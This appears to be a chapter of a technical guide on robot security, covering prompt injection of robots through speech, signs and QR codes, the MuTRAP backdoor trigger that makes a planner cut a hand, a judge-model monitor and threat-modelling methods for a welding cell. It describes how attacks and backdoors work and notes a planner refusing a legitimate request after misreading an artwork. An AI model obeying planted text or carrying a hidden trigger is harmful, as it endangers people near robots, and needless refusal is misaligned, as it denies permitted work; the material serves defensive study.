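Developers often make a vision-language-action model by further training a public model that already handles images and text. The method in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses only that public model to design an adversarial patch, so the attacker doesn't need access to the robot's own model. Keeping a robot's model secret may therefore protect it less than the 10% result for ACT suggests.

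### Text and speech that a robot treats as commands

Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI model treats words from an outsider as instructions. A chatbot might come across such words on a web page, but a robot can also read them on a sign or hear them in a room.

Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports on a demonstration at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference in which a team called BT6 used a Unitree Go2 robot dog with two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. The team reached the robot only through its ordinary camera and microphone, without breaking into the controller, stealing a password or changing the firmware. Phrases spoken nearby could make the robot behave more aggressively. In another test, the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in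 black shoes, run up to them and jump.

BT6 calls this kinetic prompt injection and describes three kinds of failure:

- the robot moves in a way that conflicts with its task or safety requirements;
- the attacker's words replace the operator's as the source of commands;
- the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of what it heard or read earlier.

The last of these is especially serious if the operator can stop the robot only by telling it to stop, because that command goes through the same compromised model. A stop button wired to a separate safety controller would still work. BT6 also found a command in the Go2's firmware that turns off obstacle avoidance, so bystanders should not rely on that feature as they could on an independent safety function. Antipov gives no success rate or contact force, so the demonstration is best taken as proof only that the attack is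 possible.

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes attacks that used misleading text on signs. The attacks worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. Researchers adjusted the text's position, colour and size, and its appearance could determine whether an attack worked, for reasons they do not fully understand.

Some studies test the planning model without moving a robot. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested three leading models on overhead pictures of a sorting task with misleading text in the workspace, running 5,670 evaluations, including controls. This design compares the models fairly, but it cannot show whether an arm would have completed the harmful plan or hit a limit first.

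Ignoring all text in its surroundings would protect a robot from malicious text, but the robot would also miss text meant to prevent harm. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) included two tests of this problem with a small JetCobot arm. In one, a user asked the robot to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten note saying the rabbit's paint was still wet. GPT-4o, which planned the robot's actions without protection, ignored the note. In the other, the researchers placed an artwork with the words "stop look around" nearby, and GPT-4o treated the words as a safety warning and refused a legitimate request. The researchers' own filter handled both cases correctly, but two cases are too few to establish how reliable it is.

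### A hidden trigger in the planning model

An attacker can also corrupt a model before the robot goes into service. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026) demonstrates this with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that starts only when a particular word appears in the request.

The attack uses soft prompts, a common way of adapting language models. A central server runs a large general model that the attacker cannot change. Each robot has its own soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers added to every request to adapt the model to a job such as kitchen work. The attacker either supplies the training data for the soft prompt or has access to its training, and pairs a nonsense word with a harmful plan in some of the training examples while keeping the rest normal.

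The attacker does not need access to the robot's hardware, but someone has to get the trigger word into a request later. A model that has been attacked this way can behave well in testing and then behave differently in use.

#### How well the trigger worked

Seven language models were tested on household tasks, with two triggers each. The harmful plan was to find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. Success rates ranged from 97.3% to 100%. The score includes partial credit for each harmful step, so a score of 97.3% means that at least 92% of the plans contained all three.

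Without a trigger, the compromised models' plans were at least 99.4% free of the harmful steps. The researchers also ran plans for six ordinary tasks in a household simulator. GPT2-Large's average success rate was 53.2% without the attack and 56.8% with it, and the rates for the other models tested also changed little. An integrator who checks only whether the robot does its job would therefore be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

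One model can hold many triggers. In a test with 20 triggers, even the least effective worked 98.1% of the time. In another test, two triggers produced different harmful plans, one of which was to put a cat on a stove, and each trigger worked 99.1% of the time.

Unrelated words sometimes also set off the attack. With ten optimised triggers in GPT2-Large, this happened in 2.5% of cases, compared with 71.6% for triggers chosen by hand. If the 2.5% rate held for any random word, a tester who added random words to 100 requests would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one harmful plan. This test is easy to run, but it would be less likely to reveal a backdoor that unrelated words set off less often.

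#### The toy knife demonstration

The team ran a compromised planner on a UR5e arm with a gripper, mounted on a mobile base. The table held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. When the trigger word was added to a request to serve an apple, the planner produced a six-step plan for the robot to put the apple on the board, pick up the knife and cut the hand.

The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out the corrupted plan with ordinary movements. It does not measure the risk of injury, since the researchers do not report contact forces or the settings of the arm's safety functions. The team tested fairly small models, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and could not test proprietary ones.

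### Using another model to check the plan

The same group presented a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), at the conference. It uses a separate, trusted language model as a judge and halts the robot if the judge finds a harmful step. The system removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then gives the judge one step at a time. After each step, the system updates a record of where things are and what has happened to them.

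This record is meant to expose harm that develops slowly, through steps that don't look especially dangerous on their own. For example, a plan might have the robot pour bleach into a cup, do several unrelated jobs, and later serve coffee in the same cup.

The researchers tested the system by inserting harmful behaviour from a set of 91 examples into 750 harmless household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The researchers compared the step-by-step method with a simple check that gives the judge the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

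| Judge | Simple check: precision | Simple check: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, the more elaborate method was worse overall because it caused many more false alarms and caught almost no additional harmful plans. The judges flagged steps that seemed suspicious out of context, such as walking towards a rubbish bin, and steps that were merely wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels.

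The method did help three other models that had performed poorly with the simple check, such as Phi-4, which had caught only 50.7% of the harmful plans. Removing irrelevant objects raised recall for these models by up to about 30% on the harder cases, and the step-by-step record improved it further. Every model was worst at detecting the loss of belongings, such as keys or a phone being thrown away. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

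False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use, where nearly all plans are harmless. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, only about one alarm in 54 is genuine, so users may soon start to override them.

The detection rates also do not show how often PROTEA would stop the knife attack, because Altaweel and colleagues tested fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, lost items and poisoning, but not blade injuries. A plan that ends with cutting a hand is probably easy to recognise. But if an attack changes only the camera images, the plan is still to cut the apple, so it contains no harmful step for the judge to detect.

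### What ordinary safety functions would stop

Speed, force and separation limits apply regardless of why the model chose a movement. A safety controller that stops the arm at 250 millimetres per second does so whether the command came from a programming error, a printed patch or a poisoned planner. This works only if the model cannot change the limits and the safety functions have their own sources of information.

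In the knife test on the UR3, separation monitoring with its own laser scanner should have stopped the arm before the blade reached the person, if the integrator had included the knife's length when setting the separation distance. The altered camera images would not have affected the scanner. But if the same camera had supplied images to both the model and the system that detects people, the attacker might have been able to deceive both.

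Force limiting protects people much less when a robot is holding a knife, which can pierce skin at less than the permitted force. If a planning model can direct the robot to pick up any object in the room, the integrator's assessment of tools and workpieces can become wrong within seconds.

A kitchen robot is also harder to protect than the welding cell. Someone preparing food beside it may put a hand on the cutting board at any time. A robot that stops whenever a hand is near is safe but not much help, so its owner has a reason to allow closer contact.

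Safety functions also do not fully protect equipment. A fixed boundary can keep the arm away from a machine tool, but it cannot stop the robot from putting a phone in a kettle it is allowed to use. The robot's speed, force and position may all be normal while it handles the wrong object.

### A handover of hot tea

Huang and colleagues give handing someone a cup of hot tea as an example of a dangerous task for a robot. Suppose the robot's arm has a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second near people and a force limit suitable for contact. A planning model lists the steps, a judge checks the list, and a vision-language-action model controls the movements.

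An attacker first uses a printed patch to try to make the arm rush towards the person at one metre per second. The plan is unchanged, so the judge does not reject it, but the speed limit triggers a protective stop before the arm reaches that speed. The stop prevents a hard blow but may spill some tea. If the arm slows at 2 metres per second squared, the surface of the tea tilts by about 12 degrees and rises by about 8 millimetres at the front of a cup 8 centimetres wide. Sloshing can raise it further.

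Now suppose the patch makes the gripper open while the cup is 40 centimetres above the person's lap. The speed at which the tea lands is

v = √(2 × 9.81 × 0.4) ≈ 2.8 m/s

This is about eleven times the arm's speed limit, but the arm may be standing still. A full cup weighs about 3 newtons, far too little to exceed a force limit. Monitored standstill would not trigger either if it covers only the arm's joints, because opening the gripper does not move them.

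Finally, the attacker uses a hidden trigger to make the planner choose a cup of cleaning fluid. The arm delivers it slowly and gently, and every safety function works as designed. The judge could prevent this, because the wrong liquid appears in the plan.

| What the attacker changes | Check of the plan | Speed, force and separation limits |
|---|---|---|
| The arm moves too fast | Finds nothing wrong | Stop the arm, though tea may spill |
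| The gripper opens too early | Finds nothing wrong | Do not react |
| The cup contains cleaning fluid | May stop the robot | Do not react |

Neither layer prevents the early release. Preventing it would require another rule, enforced by a monitor that the AI model cannot override. For example, the rule could let the gripper open only when a sensor confirms that the person is holding the cup.

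## How to derive a threat model from safety requirements

A robot cell's safety analysis is a better starting point for a threat model than a list of known attacks, which shows what researchers have done to other robots but not which attacks matter in that cell. The safety analysis already lists the accidents that could happen and the rules meant to prevent them. Each rule depends on conditions, such as a sensor detecting the operator, and an attacker can defeat the rule by making one of those conditions false.

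An integrator can derive a threat model from the safety analysis in seven steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, including damaged equipment and halted production.
2. Take each safety requirement, and write a new requirement for any loss that none of them covers.
3. List everything that must be true for the requirement to hold.
4. Work out who could make each condition false, and what access they would need.
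5. Rank the resulting threats.
6. Assign a countermeasure to each threat and a person to look after it.
7. Record what the model excludes and why.

In *Impact of security on safety*, Karachristou and Clark describe a similar cycle for an arc-welding cobot cell. They start from a diagram of the cell and a list of security goals, and repeat the analysis after choosing countermeasures, because a countermeasure can create new threats. For example, a camera added to recognise operators' faces also gives an attacker another way into the system. An integrator should likewise repeat the seven steps after choosing countermeasures, and again whenever somebody adds or removes equipment.

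### The welding cell's safety requirements

The spot-welding cell described earlier is based on a real one at a British company. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes that cell and a replica at the University of Sheffield. A light barrier guards the hand-over area and a range finder guards the welding machine. Either sensor can trigger a stop if somebody comes too close while the robot or the welding machine is active. According to *YAP* (2020), the safety controller works on top of the repeated cycle of fetching, welding and returning workpieces. It acts when a dangerous event occurs, but does not run the welding task itself.

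The losses to prevent are injury to an operator, damage to the robot or welding machine, halted production and weak welds. Gleirscher and colleagues give four rules for preventing collisions and burns from welding sparks.

| Situation | Required response | When normal work may resume |
|---|---|---|
| The operator and the robot use the hand-over area at the same time | The robot goes into monitored standstill | The operator has left the area |
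| The operator approaches the hand-over area while the robot is elsewhere | The robot limits its force if it is bringing a workpiece | The operator has left the area |
| Someone is inside the cell while the robot is moving or the welding machine is on | The welding machine switches off and the robot uses separation monitoring | The person has left and acknowledged a notification |
| Someone is close to the welding spot while both machines are working | The welding machine switches off and the robot goes into monitored standstill | The person has left and acknowledged a notification, and someone has completed a reset |

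The last column matters as much for security as the others, because an attacker who cannot prevent a stop may still be able to end it while somebody is within the robot's reach.

### Tracing the hand-over rule from sensor to brakes

Suppose the light barrier is half a metre in front of the place where the robot sets down workpieces, and the operator's hand moves at 1.6 metres per second. The hand gets there 0.31 seconds after it breaks the beam. With the reaction time of 0.08 seconds and stopping time of 0.15 seconds from the earlier UR5 example, the arm is at rest after 0.23 seconds, 0.08 seconds before the hand arrives.

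This calculation gives engineers a testable requirement for delayed messages. The safety controller must stop the arm if the barrier's signal is more than 0.08 seconds late. If a false payload value hides extra weight that increases the stopping time to 0.25 seconds, as in the earlier example, the arm needs 0.33 seconds in total and the hand arrives before it stops.

The table traces the rule through each part of the system. Releasing the standstill has its own row because the rule also has to hold until the operator has left.

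| Part | What must be true | Who could make it false | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The light barrier covers every way in and nobody has muted it | An operator or contractor at the cell | Test the barrier at the start of each shift |
| Message | The signal is genuine and at most 0.08 s late | Someone who controls a device on the cell's network | Authentication code and time limit |
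| Configuration | The barrier's signal triggers a standstill, and the payload is correct | Someone with the integrator's laptop or password | Digital signature, with the key kept off that laptop |
| Safety controller | It runs the approved program | Someone who controls the engineering computer or the supplier's updates | Signed updates and a key switch that blocks reprogramming |
| Brakes | They stop the arm within 0.15 s | A maintainer with tools | Measure the stopping time after each repair |
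| Release | The standstill lasts until the operator has left | Someone who can forge an "area clear" signal | A second sensor that must also show the area is clear |

All six conditions have to be true for the rule to protect the operator, so an attacker only has to make one of them false:

rule holds = sensor AND message AND configuration AND controller AND brakes AND release

rule fails = NOT sensor OR NOT message OR NOT configuration OR NOT controller OR NOT brakes OR NOT release

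Safety engineers use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find conditions they have overlooked. They apply guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "too late" to each function of a system. Applying "too late" to the barrier's signal, for example, leads to the time limit above.

All six threats could lead to the same injury, so the integrator has to rank them by other properties. A false configuration should come first here, because an attacker can create it remotely and it can weaken all four rules until somebody notices. A changed safety program could do more damage but usually takes more skill. Tampering with the brakes comes last because it requires tools, time beside the robot and a way to avoid detection in the next stopping test.

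#### Recording what the model excludes

An exclusion should state the reason, who accepted it, and what would make it invalid. The integrator might leave theft of welding programs to the company's IT department because it injures nobody, but should reconsider if the server that holds the programs also stores safety passwords. The integrator could reasonably leave out sabotage of the brakes if a locked cabinet protects them and somebody checks that the lock resists simple tools, since Quarta and colleagues opened one with a screwdriver.

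Without such a record, a later maintainer can't tell whether the integrator considered a threat and rejected it or never thought of it. The record also gives the company a list of changes to watch for, such as a new outside connection.

### Damage when nobody is present

Each of the four rules applies only when a person is in a particular place, so none of them covers an attack that drives the gripper into the welding machine while the cell is empty. An integrator who derived threats only from these rules would miss that attack.

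Damage to the welding machine belongs in the threat model because it is on the list of losses. No existing rule prevents it, so the integrator has to write one that forbids the arm, gripper and workpiece from striking the machine. Compliance with this rule depends on correct positions in the task program, the correct tool length, a welding machine that is where the program assumes, and an accurate signal that its electrodes are open. A remote attacker who can change the task program could make those positions wrong without touching the safety configuration.

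The robot has to reach the welding machine to do its job, which limits how far from the machine a protective boundary can be. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the arm travels about 33 centimetres before it stops. A boundary that far away would make welding impossible. If the safety controller instead limits the arm to 0.1 metres per second close to the machine, the arm stops within about 1 centimetre. The slower approach adds some time to every production cycle, so the company has to decide whether protecting the welding machine is worth the extra time.

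Stored joint limits need the same protection. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) warns that many robots keep these limits in an ordinary file, and that an attacker who removes them could destroy the robot.

### Who the attackers are

Quarta and colleagues divided attackers into those on the network and those who can touch the robot. A threat model for a whole cell needs narrower categories, because a contractor and an operator can both touch the robot but do very different things to it.

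The IEC 62443 standards grade protection by the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and moderate motivation. Level 4 covers attacks with the same specialist knowledge but extensive resources and high motivation. The last column below is approximate because the standards do not assign levels to job titles.

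| Adversary | Usual access | Skill and resources | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who makes a mistake | Teach pendant | No intent to do harm | 1 |
| Operator with a grudge | Teach pendant, sensors and buttons | Knows the cell, has simple tools | 2 |
| Contractor | Laptop on the robot's network, sometimes with safeguards open | Knows this type of robot | 2 or 3 |
| Integrator or supplier | Safety passwords and software updates, often for many sites | Specialist knowledge | 3 |
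| Remote criminal | Office network or remote maintenance link | General skills, sometimes with hired specialists | 2 or 3 |
| State | Any of the above | Specialists and a large budget | 4 |
| Nearby stranger | Radio range, or the view of a camera | Simple tools and published instructions | 2 |

An integrator or supplier is more likely to be an attacker's victim than an attacker. Its access still belongs in the threat model, because an attacker who takes over its computers gets all of that access.

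The levels describe an attacker's strength rather than access, so a high level does not necessarily stop an insider. A level 4 system may resist a team of specialists and still accept a dangerous payload value from an employee who is allowed to enter one. Karachristou and Clark consider current employees the hardest attackers to account for, because they have physical access and understand the system. Former employees still understand the system, and some may still have access that should have been removed.

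### Does AI make attacker skill a bad reason for exclusion?

Companies often exclude a threat because they assume only a specialist could carry it out. The difference between levels 2 and 3 depends partly on the same assumption. If software can supply knowledge of industrial controllers cheaply, a criminal with general skills may become a level 3 attacker without training.

The most direct evidence for robots comes from the 2026 tests by IOActive and Alias Robotics described earlier. Their AI agent found flaws in three machines, but none was an industrial robot with a certified safety controller. The tests are therefore better evidence of how easily an attacker can find a way into a robot than of how easily an attacker can defeat a safety function.

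Finding a flaw is only part of attacking a robot cell. The Triton attackers had specialist knowledge and still appear to have shut the plant down by mistake. To injure somebody deliberately, an attacker has to know how the arm will move, where people stand and whether a hidden safeguard will stop the arm. AI can help an attacker interpret stolen programs and drawings, but it cannot operate a physical key switch in a locked cabinet.

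| Reason for excluding a threat | Is it still good enough? |
|---|---|
| The attacker would have to find an unknown flaw | No |
| Few outsiders understand this old controller | No |
| The attacker would need the cell's program and layout | Only if the company protects those files |
| The attacker would have to open a cabinet or turn a key | Yes, if someone checks the lock and the key |
| Nobody would gain from injuring an operator | Only for deliberate injury, since an extortionist may cause one by accident |

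Manufacturers can use the same tools to find flaws before criminals do, but this helps a factory only after it has installed the fixes, which robot makers have been slow to provide or document. For a new threat model, it is safer to assume that the attacker knows about a flaw in every networked computer, and to base exclusions on physical access or on equipment that software cannot change.

### What four methods find in the same cell

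Security engineers have several established methods for finding and ranking threats. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that such structured methods rely heavily on expert opinion, so the quality of the result depends on the analyst.

#### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. Its name is an acronym for the six kinds of threat an analyst looks for in each part of a system.

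| Threat | Example in the welding cell |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone or something else | A laptop sends signals as if it were the light barrier |
| Tampering: changing data, software or equipment | An intruder changes the stored payload |
| Repudiation: hiding or denying an action | The intruder deletes the record of that change |
| Information disclosure: revealing private data | A competitor copies the welding programs |
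| Denial of service: making a system unavailable | Repeated false alarms keep the robot stopped |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining extra rights | An operator's account can suddenly change safety limits |

STRIDE helps an analyst notice parts that a safety engineer might ignore, such as logs and user accounts. Karachristou and Clark used it to list 53 threats to their arc-welding cell. The list includes suppressed alarms and misuse of safety features to stop production, but it does not link each threat to a particular safety function. Such a long list can make it hard to see which six or seven threats could seriously injure the operator.

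STRIDE could also miss the collision with the welding machine if an authorised but careless programmer caused it. An analyst would find the same collision under tampering if an attacker caused it, but would not learn from that category that the safety functions do nothing when nobody is in the cell.

#### The ROS 2 threat model and DREAD

ROS 2 is a widely used collection of open-source software for building robots. Moulard and colleagues list threats to robots in general and then apply them to specific machines. One is MARA, a six-axis arm from Acutronic Robotics that picks up and places objects. Each joint has its own computer. Alias Robotics' *Threat Modeling the MARA Robot* explains that the arm's internal network is exposed at every module so that users can add parts. An attacker could therefore attach a counterfeit joint or gripper.

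The model divides the installation into five trust zones: the manufacturer's firmware development, the update system, the robot, the industrial computer that controls it, and the user's own software. This division is also useful for the welding cell because it includes the supplier's update server in the analysis, even though that server may be in another country.

Moulard and colleagues then rank the general threats with DREAD. They score damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 3 and add the five scores, so the total is between 5 and 15. An attacker who changes configuration values scores 15, which fits the welding cell well. Other results are odd:

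| Threat | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Changing configuration values without permission | 3 | 15 |
| Reading configuration values without permission | 1 | 13 |
| Hijacking the robot's long-range communication | 3 | 10 |

The draft ranks reading settings above hijacking a robot because reading them is easier, even though it has the lowest possible damage score. The draft also marks reading settings as affecting physical safety, and changing them as affecting it only indirectly or under certain conditions, which is probably backwards.

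In a later test of MARA, Alias Robotics found 27 flaws, 2 of them critical and 6 high. In one, which Acutronic fixed, the motor drivers accepted commands beyond the joints' physical capabilities. The threat model had included this danger, with a recommendation to set limits in the drivers. The testers started from the threats in the model, so the test shows that the model led them to real flaws but doesn't show that it was complete.

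The model is weaker on false readings that look plausible. Its recommended checks for a falsified sensor look for noise and out-of-range readings, and it then lists the risk as mitigated. Neither check would catch a false "area clear" signal in the welding cell, because that signal is a normal reading.

#### Attack trees

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into ways of reaching it. At an OR branch any one way is enough, while at an AND branch the attacker has to complete every step. The six ways of breaking the hand-over rule form the first OR branch of a tree whose goal is "the arm moves while the operator's hand is in the way".

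Engineers can compare attack paths by estimating how long each step takes. Suppose an attacker needs two days to reach the cell's network. From there, getting a configuration password takes three days, and forging a release signal takes one. The times for steps joined by AND add up, so the two paths take five and three days. The attacker can choose either path, so the attack takes three days. Better passwords would not change that, but protecting the release signal would increase it to five days.

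Trees are good for examining a few serious threats in detail and finding countermeasures that block several paths. But they cover only goals that someone has already written at the top, so a tree for injuring the operator will not contain the collision in the empty cell.

#### STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec adds deliberate interference to Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method by Nancy Leveson. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that Leveson developed STPA because many accidents come from unsafe interactions between parts that are all working correctly. The analyst models the system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and looks for commands that would be unsafe in context. For the welding cell, the analyst might find four:

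- the safety controller does not command a stop when the operator reaches in;
- it lets the robot resume while the operator is still there;
- it commands the stop too late;
- it ends the standstill too soon.

The analyst then looks for causes. According to *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), these can be flaws in the controller's inputs, its calculations, its model of the current situation, its outputs or the feedback it receives. In STPA-Sec, the analyst also considers how somebody could cause each flaw on purpose.

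This method can find a problem that the six-part trace misses. Suppose the operator is at the hand-over area while a maintainer is inside the cell. When the operator leaves, the hand-over rule allows normal operation, but the maintainer still needs separation monitoring. A safety controller that applied each rule separately could speed up the robot beside the maintainer, even if the signals were genuine and the configuration was correct. An attacker who knew this would only have to wait until the operator left while a maintainer was still inside.

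STPA-Sec gives little information about which software flaw an attacker would use, and it does not rank its findings. It finds only problems that lead to a loss the analyst has listed, so the list has to include stolen programs and damaged machines.

| Method | Most useful for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Accounts, logs, networks and other parts outside the safety analysis | Which threats defeat a safety function |
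| DREAD | A quick first discussion of priorities | Severe threats that are hard to carry out |
| Attack tree | Comparing routes to one known goal | Goals that nobody has listed |
| STPA-Sec | Unsafe timing and interactions between working parts | Specific software flaws |

STPA-Sec is the best starting point for a cell this size because it begins with the losses and safety rules. The integrator can then apply STRIDE to the parts on each path and draw attack trees for the few worst threats. DREAD totals add little to a simple note of each threat's damage and required access, and they combine the two into one number.

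### Severity scores

Manufacturers and government agencies usually publish a score from 0 to 10 with each software flaw. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. In 2018, Alias Robotics and IOActive proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) as an alternative because CVSS 3.0 did not count physical harm.

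#### One flaw, two scores

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, compare the two systems on a flaw in small robots from the company Robotis. Anyone who could reach the robot over its network could move its joints without logging in. For this flaw, the formulas are

ease of attack = 8.22 × access × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 × age

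impact = 6.42 × (0.8064 + 1.2 × safety)

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The 0.8064 represents a serious loss of both integrity and availability. CVSS 3.0 has no values for age or safety, which is the same as setting age to 1 and safety to 0.

| | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Any network: 0.85 | Nearby network and restricted physical access: 0.62 × 0.4 = 0.248 |
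| Age of the flaw | Not counted | One to three years: 1.2 |
| Ease of attack | 3.89 | 1.36 |
| Safety | Not counted | Harm to surroundings: 0.15 |
| Impact | 5.18 | 6.33 |
| Score | 9.1, critical | 7.7, high |

The robot scoring system gives a lower score because these robots were mostly educational toys that rarely had a wireless connection. That seems sensible, but the score depends heavily on one judgement about safety. It would be 6.6 with no safety effect and 9.3 with possible harm to people.

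The age value is also hard to defend. An old flaw scores higher because the manufacturer should have fixed it by then, which criticizes the manufacturer rather than measuring what an attacker can do. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues give three different values for flaws of this age (1.1, 1.2 and 1.3), and only 1.2 produces their published score.

Later scores can be uneven. In Alias Robotics' *Penetration Testing Universal Robots*, a flaw that only lets an outsider discover valid user names on a robot scores 5.9 in CVSS and 7.9 in RVSS. That RVSS score is higher than the one for taking control of a Robotis robot's joints. A similar user-name flaw in MARA's update server scored only 5.3 in RVSS, partly because of its location. A plant manager who compared only the scores could easily fix the wrong flaw first.

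#### Safety in CVSS 4.0

The current version of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) gives manufacturers an optional safety label that does not affect the score. Only the organisation that uses the product can enter a safety value that changes the score, because it knows where the product is and who works near it. The score published with a robot's security advisory therefore normally leaves out injury, and the plant has to recalculate the score to include it.

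The CVSS v4 safety value applies if an attack could predictably cause a major injury or worse, as defined in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. A broken arm and several deaths therefore receive the same value. *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, shows that this value always puts a flaw in the highest of three groups for effects on other systems. A wrecked welding machine does not count as a safety effect, but CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* offers a separate scale that includes property damage and financial loss.

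Vulnerability scoring systems such as CVSS rate flaws, but many threats in the welding cell do not require one. For example, a contractor can enter a false payload with a valid password without exploiting any flaw. An integrator can use CVSS to decide which updates to install first, but should rank threats by consequence and required access.

### Should a possible death depend on likelihood?

Safety engineers traditionally multiply likelihood by severity to estimate risk. CVSS 4.0 also has a metric for attack likelihood, based on whether anyone has published or used an exploit for the flaw. STPA has no step for estimating likelihood. People who combine safety and security therefore disagree about whether an attack that could kill someone deserves less attention because it is unlikely.

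The argument for ranking threats by likelihood is partly that safety budgets are limited. Almost any powerful robot could kill somebody, so a list that puts every possible death first doesn't set priorities. Ordinary robot accidents have killed many people, while no attack is publicly known to have injured anyone. A factory that spends its safety budget on unlikely attacks and neglects a broken light barrier has probably made its workers less safe.

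The argument against ranking threats by expected loss is that nobody can calculate the probability of a fatal attack. Suppose a company expects a theft of welding programs once in 100 years at a cost of €100,000, or €1,000 a year on average. It values preventing a death at €5 million. If it guesses that the chance of a fatal attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is €5,000 a year and the attack ranks above the theft. If it guesses 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is €50 a year and the attack ranks far below the theft. The company can't tell from the absence of known cases which guess is right for its own cell.

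Attackers also react to the ranking, so a threat that every company ignores because it seems unlikely becomes more attractive to them. A worn range finder does not react to the ranking. If it misses one person in 10,000 and people approach it 20 times a day, it misses somebody about once every 500 days, and usually not at the most dangerous moment. An attacker can make it miss whenever the arm is moving fastest.

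In Gleirscher and Calinescu's mathematical model of the cell, an undetected hazard can arise with a set probability or through a choice that has no probability. A safety engineer can use probabilities for worn sensors, and a security engineer can treat the same failure as the attacker's choice and look for the worst result.

The most defensible compromise is to use likelihood to decide which threats to address first, but not to remove a potentially fatal threat from the model. Removing one should require a checkable physical reason, such as a steel stop that prevents the arm from reaching the operator. With similar caution, FIRST's CVSS 4.0 calculates a flaw's score as if attacks were already happening if an organisation has no reliable evidence about them.

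### A hospital robot and a warehouse humanoid

The seven steps stay the same for robots that move around, but many of the answers change. The table compares the welding cell with a wheeled robot that delivers medicines in a hospital and a humanoid that carries boxes in a warehouse.

| | Welding cell | Hospital delivery robot | Warehouse humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People nearby | Trained staff | Patients, visitors and staff | Trained staff |
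| Additional losses | None | Late or missing medicine, images of patients | Falls onto people or goods |
| Usual safe response | Stand still | Stop without blocking a door or bed | Put down the load and get into a stable position |
| Additional attackers | None | Visitors who can touch the robot | Anyone in radio range, and other infected robots |

#### The hospital robot

In a hospital, a delay can be as harmful as a wrong movement. An attacker who stops the robot in a corridor may block a resuscitation team or delay a patient's medicine. An integrator who copied the welding cell's threat model would treat both as lost production. The hospital needs a requirement that the robot delivers urgent medicine on time or alerts somebody who can, and another that staff can always push the robot out of the way.

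Meeting the rule that the robot must not hit anyone also depends on more conditions than it would for a fixed arm. The map must be correct, the robot must know its position, and lifts and automatic doors must send accurate signals. A patient with a walking frame may be unable to step aside, so the integrator cannot assume that people will avoid a slow robot.

Loss of communication needs its own entry. Moulard and colleagues recommend commands that remain safe if the connection fails, such as a destination instead of a speed. A robot told to drive at half a metre per second might keep going after losing contact, while one given a destination would stop when it got there.

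Physical access is much harder to exclude in a public area than in a factory. RVSS gives a robot in a public area an access value of 0.62, compared with 0.4 in a restricted area and 0.2 for an isolated robot. These values are rough, but they rank the three settings correctly. A delivery robot may spend hours in corridors where a stranger can reach its sockets, cover a sensor or put a misleading sign in front of its camera.

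#### The warehouse humanoid

Unlike the welding cell, a humanoid needs a requirement that the robot must not fall on anybody. Meeting it depends on working balance sensors, enough power, a correct value for the load's weight and a computer that sends commands to the legs on time. Moulard and colleagues' general list includes an attack that disrupts a robot's internal timing. This might only trigger a stop on a fixed arm, but it could make a humanoid lose its balance.

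A fall also changes the safety distance. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit somebody about 1.7 metres away even if its feet do not move, and farther away if it is holding a box. If it fell like a rigid, uniform pole, the speed of its head at the floor would be

v = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

This is nearly 30 times the usual manual speed limit for an industrial arm. A real humanoid would bend and might catch itself, but a compromised one might make no attempt to break its fall.

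The emergency stop appears in the threat model twice, as a protection and as a command an attacker might send. The integrator must find out whether it cuts power to the legs, how far away people need to be if it does, and who can trigger it remotely. "The robot stops" is not a sufficient safety requirement until the integrator has answered those questions.

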